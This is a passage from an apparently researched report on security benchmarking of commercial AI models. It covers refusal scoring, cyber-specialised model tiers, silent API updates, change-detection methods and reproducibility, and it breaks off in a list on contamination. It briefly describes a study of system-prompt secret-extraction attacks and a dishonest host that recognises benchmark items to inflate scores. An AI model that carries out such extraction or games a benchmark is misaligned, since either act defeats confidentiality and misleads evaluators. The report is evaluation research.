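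The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis has the most useful display of refusals, because it charts safety blocks next to successes, so a reader can count the blocks as failures or set them aside. Defenders can't ignore refusals, because Artificial Analysis found safety blocks common enough to need their own category even though none of the index's tasks asks for a working exploit.

In December the same company launched an index in which a refusal can raise the score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes this Safety Index, which combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The harms covered include offensive cyber. The two indexes are compatible because one tests requests for defensive work and the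 other tests requests for help with serious harm. But a provider that tightens its filters may rise in one and fall in the other, and a buyer who reads only one will miss the other effect.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models for the Safety Index through their providers' own APIs, and runs models with downloadable weights locally, without filters. This reasonably approximates what a determined user could get, but a gap in the index between a commercial and a downloadable model may come from the provider's filter rather than the model's training.

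### Versions for approved customers

OpenAI now sells some of its security capability separately. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. Access is through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. According to *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*, the company recommends that most defenders start with the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer of the usual system-level measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers in the upper tier, Daybreak Red.

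The two kinds of access affect a comparison differently. With the first kind, an approved customer uses the same model as everyone else, but with looser filters. The gap between an approved and an ordinary account's scores then shows how much the safeguards lower the score, apart from chance. The 19-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5's two rows in the Vals AI table is probably an example.

The second kind is a separately trained model, and a gap between its score and the general version's can reflect both permissiveness and skill. The balance between the two has changed over time. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and that it didn't expect the model to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. Permissiveness alone evidently doesn't ensure the highest score, since GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 34 in Booz Allen's September ranking and the newer general model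 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.

GPT-6 Cyber differs in that OpenAI also presents it as more capable. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra with further security training, and OpenAI rates its hacking ability "Critical" under its own framework for dangerous capabilities, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. In the same research harness, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166. GPT-6 Cyber is a newer generation of model, has security training and may have looser permissions, so the whole difference can't be credited to any one of these.

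Comparing two restricted models is cleaner. On ExploitGym, an OpenAI test of whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability, Bot Mutiny reports 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI built both for approved security work, so refusals probably explain less of that gap.

Comparing providers is even harder, because refusals can depend on the tester's account. If a tester has an approved account with one provider and an ordinary account with another, the results partly reflect that difference in access. Testing every model through an ordinary account is fair to customers without approval, but it penalises providers that keep their strictest filters for unknown users. Using the most permissive account each provider offers comes closer to a comparison of skill, but it still isn't equal treatment, because each company decides whom to approve and what to let them do, and some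 don't offer approved accounts.

### Which rule answers which question

A buyer who wants to know what results its own staff will get should count refusals as failures, provided that the tester used the same kind of account. A GPT-6 Cyber score, for example, is of little use to a company that OpenAI hasn't approved. In the worked example, this buyer would choose B or neither. Even if A could have solved the 20 items it refused, it would not have solved them for this buyer.

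This rule penalizes providers for caution and favors lax ones, so a company that worries about misuse by its own staff or by intruders should also look at a separate safety measure. Adding credit for refusals to the capability score would hide from the buyer how much work the model completes.

Buyers should still see refusals in a separate column, because they do less harm than wrong answers. Staff notice an explicit refusal at once and can do the work themselves, but they may deploy a patch that looks right and leaves the flaw in place.

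Readers should check that a benchmark's tasks resemble their own. Suppose a model refuses 2% of patching tasks and 60% of exploit tasks. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would show a refusal rate of 31%. A team whose tasks are 90% patching and 10% exploits would see a rate of 7.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%).

Counting refusals as failures is the most dangerous rule for a government that wants to know what a model could do if misused. If a filter causes a score of zero, the score doesn't show what approved customers, or someone who stole the model, could do, and the provider can change the filter after release. It is better to test without safeguards, as the UK institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a tester can't get that access, the score from an ordinary account is only a lower bound, and it is more prudent to plan with the upper end of the range (44% for model A).

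Researchers who want to compare two models' skill through ordinary accounts need the results on items both models attempted, and the range of possible scores on items that one of them refused. Publishers could meet all of these readers' needs by recording whether each item was solved, failed, declined by the model or stopped by a filter, and stating which permissions the account had. BB Arena's rule of leaving models out would then do little harm, because readers could add the 11 missing configurations back using whichever rule fits their question.

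## Does the API still serve the model that was tested?

A provider can change its safety filter, and most other parts of its service, the day after a benchmark run. DeepSeek's API has accepted requests for a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months, or about one every two months. A score for "deepseek-chat" without the date of the run therefore doesn't identify the model that was tested. DeepSeek described the releases in public notes, so they weren't silent updates, but software that kept requesting "deepseek-chat" moved to each new model automatically.

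### What a pinned name fixes

Testers can avoid this by pinning, which means requesting one snapshot by its exact name instead of an alias. A pinned name should fix the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. But the answers also depend on how the provider runs the model. Storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization) makes the model cheaper to run, and the provider decides how many bits to use. The provider also adds a system prompt of standing instructions, runs safety filters, and routes each request to one of many machines.

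The examples in this table come from Abraham and Bucknall and from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

| What can change | Example | Does a pinned name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target of an alias | "deepseek-chat" moved through ten releases | Yes |
| Weights | A provider trains the model further | It should, but outsiders can't check |
| Numerical precision | Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose its format | Not necessarily |
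| System prompt | The Grok chatbot on X ran with altered instructions three times in 2025 | No |
| Safety filter | Microsoft's Azure adds a default filter to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have | No |
| Routing and servers | Faults at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak | No |

APIs sometimes serve different weights under the same versioned name. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI recorded the redirect in its changelog, but a tester who didn't read it would have attributed the new model's score to the old one.

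Replicate, another host, offers stronger pinning. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do. A tester who records the hash can later check whether Replicate is still serving the same files. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offers this.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve models from several developers. They asked 29 questions about the nine providers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. One researcher answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, they looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.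 OpenAI scored highest with 23 of 37 points, Meta scored lowest with 8, and the average was 16.4.

The individual counts are more useful to a tester than the totals:

- All nine providers expose versioned names.
- Five document names that a customer can pin.
- Two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.
- None gives outsiders a way to link an API response to the version that the provider evaluated.

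GPT-5 illustrates the last problem. OpenAI's safety report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't state which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to connecting its results to the released model, because its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures in that report are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. A customer who ran the same tests through the API could therefore get lower scores even if nothing had changed since the release.

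An API response may include a snapshot name, but only the provider can confirm that the name is correct. Eight of the nine providers publish a changelog, but only two use it to flag changes relevant to safety, such as new refusal behaviour.

The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a provider secretly changes its models. A provider with poor documentation may never change a snapshot after releasing it.

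### How much versions differ

The best-known evidence that versions matter, though now mostly of historical interest, comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which asked two snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March 2023 snapshot got 84.0% right and the June snapshot 51.1%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June snapshot answered "composite" almost every time. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the gap was only 8.6 points. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

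An update can also help one prompt and hurt another. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) compared two snapshots that the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" had pointed to, one after the other. Each snapshot labeled 1,000 online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% when the prompt contained only an instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when it also included two worked examples.

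In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how well different snapshots of OpenAI models protected a secret key placed in the system prompt. They told the model to keep the key confidential, then made about 1,000 attempts per snapshot to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% against the next. If the attempts were independent, that gap is more than eight standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

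The other models varied less. The success rate was 9.56% and 8.05% for two snapshots of GPT-4 and between 1.81% and 2.31% for three of GPT-4 Turbo, and chance could explain both spreads. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 1.01% to 0.10%, or from about ten successes to one. These models are several generations old, and resisting attacks is a different skill from finding or fixing vulnerabilities. The result still matters for record-keeping, because a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would leave the success rate uncertain by a factor of more than three. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 and found that 53 gave too little detail to identify the models they used.

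Measurements from 2026 cover newer models, but not their performance on security tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour can also drift under a pinned name. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeats. When the researchers later requested maximum effort to recover that behaviour, it reasoned every time but produced only about 80% as much reasoning in total as in June. One component of the measured bias had halved while another hadn't changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The same snapshot name and effort setting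 may therefore not produce the same amount of reasoning when a benchmark is rerun a few months later.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to evaluate agents that adapt themselves. Its main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the model name were the same, and concluded that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Even so, that conclusion is probably too strong, because a fault elsewhere in the pipeline can also produce zeros, as the five-token limit did for GPT-5.4 on SecEval.

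Some announced upgrades make little difference. *HelpBench* (2026), which scores advice on privacy, safety and security, found changes of between −3% and +2% across versions of the same family and size. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol are 39 points apart in Vals AI's November table. Models that get better at writing working code don't reliably write more secure code either. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier study of code from nine GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek platforms, sampled three times between November 2023 and March 2025. By the last round, every platform could produce working code for every task when asked for revisions, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently.

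### How outsiders detect a change

Rerunning a whole benchmark is usually too expensive as a routine check. Vercel paid $128 for one DeepsecBench run of Claude Opus 5, and at that price a daily run would cost about $47,000 a year. Cheaper methods send the same short, harmless prompts at different times and test whether the answers still come from the same distribution, without trying to measure skill. Each prompt needs several repeats because an unchanged model's answers also vary. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another.

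The system in Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, works in four steps:

1. It sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. These vectors form the baseline.
2. Every few hours it repeats the requests and calculates a distance between the new answers and the baseline for each prompt, then adds up the distances.
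3. It shuffles the old and new answers together many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
4. It combines the evidence from successive checks and reports a change when the total passes a threshold. The latest answers then become the new baseline.

For each prompt, the distance is

E = 2 × mean|X − Y| − mean|X − X′| − mean|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are answers from the baseline and Y and Y′ are new ones. If nothing has changed, answers differ as much within each set as between the two, and E is close to zero.

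Leshin and colleagues tried this on models they hosted themselves. The system detected a change of model family, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They then monitored the model Kimi K2 at several hosts in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, stayed stable, while nearly every check at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. In December, the host Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a switch of hardware provider after a machine failed.

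Token probabilities give a more sensitive test. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", request one token, and record these values. They average each token's value over repeated requests and compare the averages from two periods, again using shuffles to get a p-value.

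To test this method, they made 290 altered versions of five open models. The method distinguished altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the probability that a detector scores an altered model higher than an original, so guessing would give 0.5. The method could detect a single step of additional training, the smallest such change they tried. Hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older, less accurate methods.

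The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some reassurance that its pinned names kept serving the same models, at least in 2025. They had no confirmation that the 37 changes were real. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. The method also requires token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them.

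A later method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only text output. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model switches between them even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. An unchanged model with two equally likely tokens will still give the same one three times in a row with a probability of 1/4, so three samples from one prompt aren't enough to detect a change. With five independent prompts, the probability that this happens on all of them is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. The actual test takes three samples from each of five prompts and compares how often each token appears with a stored baseline. It reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67.

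The study applied the method to 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, including Together AI's redirect of the Mistral model. These results don't show how often the leading security models change, since the study chose cheap endpoints. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide a model's reasoning, because they don't show the first token the model produces.

### Hosts that serve a cheaper model

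Many customers reach a model through a host or a reseller, which can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking for a random letter, number or colour and comparing the answers with those from a trusted endpoint. This works because models differ in which answers they give most often. The method detected most full substitutions among 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can check a reseller against the official API, but it has to assume that the official API serves the right model.

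Partial substitution is harder to find. If a host sends a share π of requests to a cheaper model, customers receive a mixture:

P(answer) = (1 − π) × P(answer from the real model) + π × P(answer from the substitute).

Suppose the real model solves 60% of items, the substitute solves 30%, and the host sends a share π = 10% of requests to the substitute. On a test with one request per item, the expected score falls only to 57%, and detecting a three-point drop takes thousands of items. Agent tests are affected more because each item takes many requests. If an agent makes 100 requests per item and the host chooses the model at random for each one, the real model would handle every request in only about 1 attempt in 38,000.

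*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for the host's temperature setting, because honest hosts use different settings. It then counts the answers that remain unusual and compares the count with a threshold based on legitimate settings. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In one condition, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution. It needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't check Claude or GPT-6.

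| Test | What the tester needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leshin and colleagues | Text answers | 800 short requests per check |
| Chauvin and colleagues, token probabilities | An API that returns probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | Text answers at temperature zero | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Miao and colleagues | Text answers and a trusted endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit of 250 requests |
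| *API-TAIL* | Text answers and the model's weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor |

A benchmark can fail to detect quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on the general test MMLU and an 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Classifiers trained to distinguish original from quantized models by their text did no better than guessing. A customer may not mind a substitute this similar, but heavier quantization can do more damage. When Evertz and colleagues ran their secret-key test on one copy of the small model CodeLlama, attacks succeeded 18% of the time at full precision and 70% at 2 bits.

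A dishonest host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. The published score would then measure the advertised model rather than the one customers get. A held-out test is harder to recognise until the host has seen its items. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware the most robust defence. The processor isolates the model and proves which software and weights are running. In their test, this reduced total output by about 3% under heavy load. It only works if the host agrees to offer it.

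### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests measures whether a model has become better or worse at security work. Parasail's replacement hardware triggered an alarm, and a new model version that finds twice as many vulnerabilities might trigger one too. The tests usually can't identify the cause either, because different weights, a new system prompt and different server software can all change the answers.

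The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that results on security tasks are unchanged. A new filter that blocks only requests for exploits would probably not change the answer to "x", but it could cause refusals on many items that the model used to solve. To catch this, testers need to include some real security items in their regular checks and use an account with the same permissions as in the original test.

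After an alarm, a tester has to rerun benchmark items to find out how the score changed, and needs about as many items as for comparing two models. The total score can hide new errors. In the study by Ma and colleagues, 87.9% of the updates that raised accuracy also made at least one correct answer wrong. On a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of these new errors were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. An update could similarly make a model better at patching but worse at exploitation, so testers should compare old and new results separately for each type of task.

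## Can someone else repeat the result later?

A tester who doubts a published score or wants to know whether it still holds can re-score the original outputs, rerun the test on the same model snapshot, or run it on the model's successor.

Re-scoring takes the least work, because the second tester repeats the extraction, scoring and averaging on the stored responses without querying the tested model. This can confirm that the published number follows from the responses, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. GPT-5.4's SecEval outputs contained only error messages. Stored copies would have exposed the faulty score at once, but re-scoring them could not have produced the correct one.

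Re-running the same snapshot can confirm that the original score didn't come from one lucky run or a faulty installation. A different score is harder to interpret, because it may be due to chance, a change in the served system, or a setting that the original testers didn't report. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so two runs of an unchanged agent should differ by no more than 4.2 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.5) 95% of the time. With 100 tasks, the figure is about 9 points. A repeat score eight points lower on a security benchmark of that size is therefore compatible with the original but only weakly confirms it.

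Testing a model's successor shows whether a conclusion about the old model also applies to the one now on sale, but it can't confirm or refute the old score. Testers who meant to re-run the original often have to test the successor instead, because the provider has withdrawn the original snapshot or the paper doesn't name it.

### Five studies out of 85

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 would run. Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until it had cost $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of their own results. They fully reproduced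 none of the five, judged two partly reproducible (those by Zhou and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues), and failed to reproduce the other three (those by Pan, Ahmed, Siddiq and their colleagues).

| Study | Task | Snapshot in the rerun | Published figures within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan | Translate programs into other languages | A guess, because the article named only GPT-4 | None of 2 |
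| Ahmed | Summarise code | A guess | None |
| Siddiq | Write text-search patterns that attackers can't exploit | A later one than the article named | 5 of 26 |
| Zhou | Find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | A guess | About two thirds |
| Xiao | Sort the entries in system logs | No difficulty reported | 25 of 32 |

The largest gap was in program translation. Pan and colleagues had reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python, and the 15 reruns had a median of 51.9%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 28 points, but the gap doesn't establish that the original figure was wrong. The rerun may have used a different snapshot of GPT-4, and Angermeir and colleagues had to assemble the software for running the translated programs themselves.

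Ahmed and colleagues proposed adding information about the code to the prompt. In the rerun, this still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. This rerun, too, probably tested a successor to the original model, and it did not reproduce the original numbers or support the advice to use this prompt.

The study of vulnerability detection is the closest to security benchmarks, but its partial success is weaker evidence of repeatability than it looks. With one prompt, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same snapshot. The published precision of 75.2% fell inside that range, but nearly any plausible figure would have. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%. A noisy measure passes this test easily, so a repeat should report the width of the range as well as whether the old figure falls inside it.

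The reruns cost about $590 in total. A university can afford that, but security agents cost far more to run. BB Arena's run of Claude Opus 5 cost $923, so 30 repeats would cost nearly $28,000.

### Which failures came from the provider?

Angermeir and colleagues list the problems they met in the 18 articles with usable-looking materials. Many articles had more than one.

| Problem | Articles affected | Who could have prevented it |
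|---|---|---|
| Missing scripts or data | 6 | Authors |
| Missing or conflicting software versions | 6 | Authors |
| Faults in the code | 5 | Authors |
| Retired model | 5 | Provider |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 | Authors |
| Materials that don't run | 2 | Authors |
| No handling of errors during long runs | 2 | Authors |
| Retired external interface | 1 | The interface's operator |

In the article-by-article list, 12 of the 13 articles that would not run had a problem on the authors' side. Three of the 13 depended on a retired model, and two of those three also had faulty code. If OpenAI had kept every model available, at most one more study would have run without repairs to the authors' materials.

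The wider sample of 85 articles shows the same pattern. Of these, 35 shared no code or data, and another 15 shared materials too incomplete to recover. Eight identified the model only by a phrase such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Fifty reported their prompts, but only 29 reported the temperature. Even among articles whose materials had earned a "reusable" badge from ACM, a professional body for computing, half no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

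The sample covers only two conferences and one provider's older models. Angermeir and colleagues also deliberately didn't ask the original authors for help, which would probably have made more of the studies reproducible. But a later tester can't count on that help, so the low number fairly measures what the published materials alone can support.

### Papers that don't identify their model

Security research has the same weakness. Evertz and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from leading security and software-engineering conferences, with two reviewers assessing each paper independently and then settling their differences. They found that 53 papers (73.6%) did not identify their models precisely, and another nine had the problem in part. None of the affected papers discussed it. Authors discussed other risks more often. For example, 21% of the papers with possible leaks of test data into training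 discussed that possibility.

Evertz and colleagues tested how much a missing snapshot name can matter by rebuilding a published method for detecting hate speech whose paper named only "GPT-4". With the June 2023 snapshot, the method caught 82% of the hateful posts. With a January 2024 preview, it caught 41%, but a larger share of the posts it flagged were hateful (96%, up from 87%). The later model seems to have applied a stricter definition of hate. A reader who knew only the name "GPT-4" could not tell which of these detectors the paper described.

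It is harder to tell whether practice has improved since 2024. More advice is available, including detailed 2025 reporting guidelines for software-engineering studies, but there is little evidence that authors follow it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of bias in commercial models, improved its record-keeping. In September 2025 its software didn't store the model name that the API returned with each answer, but a year later it stored the name for every call. However, when Berriche and colleagues audited eight security benchmarks in spring 2026, the documentation still left half of the settings undefined. An improvement is plausible, but these examples can't show how common it is.

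### When a snapshot disappears

Even a perfect description doesn't make a model available once the provider stops serving it. Facchini read the retirement policies of five providers and one host on 29 October 2026 and compared them with what had happened to particular models.

| Provider or host | Minimum notice in its policy | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | Three months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which closes on 14 January 2027 |
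| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not in general release | About three months for mistral-large-2411, retired on 31 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 will stay until at least 1 September 2027 |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | About three and a half months for gemini-2.0-flash, shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1 left its shared service on 14 May 2026 |

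OpenAI and Mistral each gave about half the notice they promise in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Both providers can also edit the documentation containing these promises at any time, and none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will remain available.

The total time a model is available, including the notice period, can also be short. The GPT-4.1 snapshot will have been available for 21 months. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash on 8 October, eight weeks later. An academic paper can easily take longer than eight weeks to get through review, so its readers may never be able to re-run the model it describes.

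A gap in service can also make a result hard to repeat. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and Fable 5 returned with the same weights but a new safety filter, so a security score from early June may be impossible to reproduce in July.

Other hosts sometimes offer a model after its developer has retired it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API, and offered one of Cohere's models for 11 months after Cohere had stopped. Re-running a benchmark on another host is closer to the original test than testing the successor model, but it is still not exact because the requests may go through different filters and server software. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. A later check therefore remains possible if Anthropic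 cooperates, but the promise gives outsiders no right to one.

Models with downloadable weights avoid most of this problem, since a tester can keep a copy. Angermeir and colleagues suggest including one as a comparison, which was missing from about half of the 85 articles they examined. The comparison can't replace the lost snapshot of the commercial model, but it can help explain a changed score. If a later team gets the same score for the downloadable model, its pipeline probably matches the original, and a changed score for the commercial model is then more likely to come from the provider.

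### Are outsiders allowed to repeat it?

A second tester also needs the provider's permission to benchmark the API. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six have terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. Of those six, only Cohere mentions benchmarking, and its terms forbid use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, which a provider could stretch to cover a benchmark. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

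In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a security team. BB Arena, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis publish scores for several of the six companies' models, which suggests that the providers tolerate independent tests in practice. The risk is greater for a tester whose result embarrasses a provider, because the provider interprets its own clause and can close the account.

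Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. The possible conditions they mention include open methods, notice to the provider and non-commercial intent. Requiring non-commercial intent could exclude the companies that produce many of the current rankings, as well as security vendors checking a competitor's claims.

### When does a result expire?

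New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, and an audit counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini tested whether results about commercial models hold for that long. Each model read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while the founder's name and university varied. A full run took 5,400 calls. The study compared runs from September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

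By the second round, providers had retired two of the four original models, and Together AI had withdrawn a third from the service that the study used, leaving only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. With identical prompts, that model's extra investment in founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over white American names fell from 0.30 to zero. The nine measured effects had changed as a group (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. Five weeks later, the extra investment in founders from elite universities was 0.38, so the model seemed steadier over weeks than over the year.

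This comparison is based on only one repeat, and the results for another model, Claude Fable 5.1, complicate it. That model's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the same five weeks, although its name did not change. Either its behaviour changed or it varies more between runs than one repeat can show. In both cases, there is little support for treating results as valid for a fixed period of one year.

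The direction of the bias did last. All 16 runs, across five providers, favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini concludes that a finding about a property common to many models can still hold after any one of them is no longer available, while a number tied to one model goes out of date when its provider changes or withdraws it. The successors also show why the original number is a poor guide. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave them about €30,000 more when it did. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but funded them 33 percentage points more often. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

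Models' security skills change faster than this bias did, and they mostly improve. Proof that a model can break into a given network will probably remain a sound guide to what attackers can do, even after the provider retires that model. A finding that no model can break in may hold only until the next release, as happened with the British institute's Zero Energy network. A change to either of two closely ranked models can also reverse their order.

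Retesting after particular events makes more sense than retesting on a fixed date. Facchini suggests retesting after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the fingerprint that some APIs return to identify the server's configuration. Abraham and Bucknall would also require providers to log every change to components such as system prompts, safety filters and routing.

### A record that others can check

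The US standards institute, NIST, set out to standardise such reporting in a draft called AI 800-2. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. Compliance would be voluntary, and the document still appears to be a draft.

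The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. It tells testers who adjust their prompts or scoring along the way to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without that log, a reader can't tell whether a score came from the first prompt or the best of 12. The guidance doesn't cover agent tests or refusal tests, which raise many of the difficulties in security benchmarking. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible, so a checkable record is necessary for some evaluations.

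The table combines advice from Evertz and colleagues, Angermeir and colleagues, and Facchini. It also includes items that security tests need because of agent harnesses and refusals.

| What to keep | What a later tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot requested, plus the model name and any fingerprint returned with each response | Check whether two runs used the same model, as far as the provider's labels allow |
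| Dates of the run, provider or host, and account permissions | Match the run to changelogs, outages and filter changes |
| Exact prompts and items, with a hash of the files | Rule out a change in the test itself |
| Temperature, effort, token and time limits, number of attempts | Give the model the same chance to succeed |
| Harness version, all software versions and machine resources | Get the test to run at all |
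| Raw outputs, including tool calls and error messages | Re-score the run after the model has gone |
| Result for each item: solved, failed, declined or filtered | Apply another rule for refusals and compare models item by item |
| Scoring code and, if a model did the marking, its snapshot and verdicts | Find scoring errors and check the marker against people |

The last row matters because the marker is often a commercial model too. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to mark answers, and once OpenAI withdraws that snapshot, nobody can repeat the marking exactly. With the stored verdicts, a later team can at least have people or another model re-mark a sample and count how many verdicts differ.

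Security testers have good reasons not to publish their complete records. Raw outputs can contain working exploits, and transcripts reveal the items of a held-out test. Testers can still publish the settings, the result for each item under a neutral label, and a hash of the complete record. They can then show the record only to an auditor they trust. If the auditor computes the same hash, the record has not changed since publication.

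## Have the models seen the test or been tuned to it?

Publishing a benchmark's items and answers lets other people check a score, but it also gives later models a chance to learn them. A model can get a flattering score in four ways:

- Its training data contains test items or their answers, which is contamination.
- Its developer trains it on tasks that closely resemble the test.
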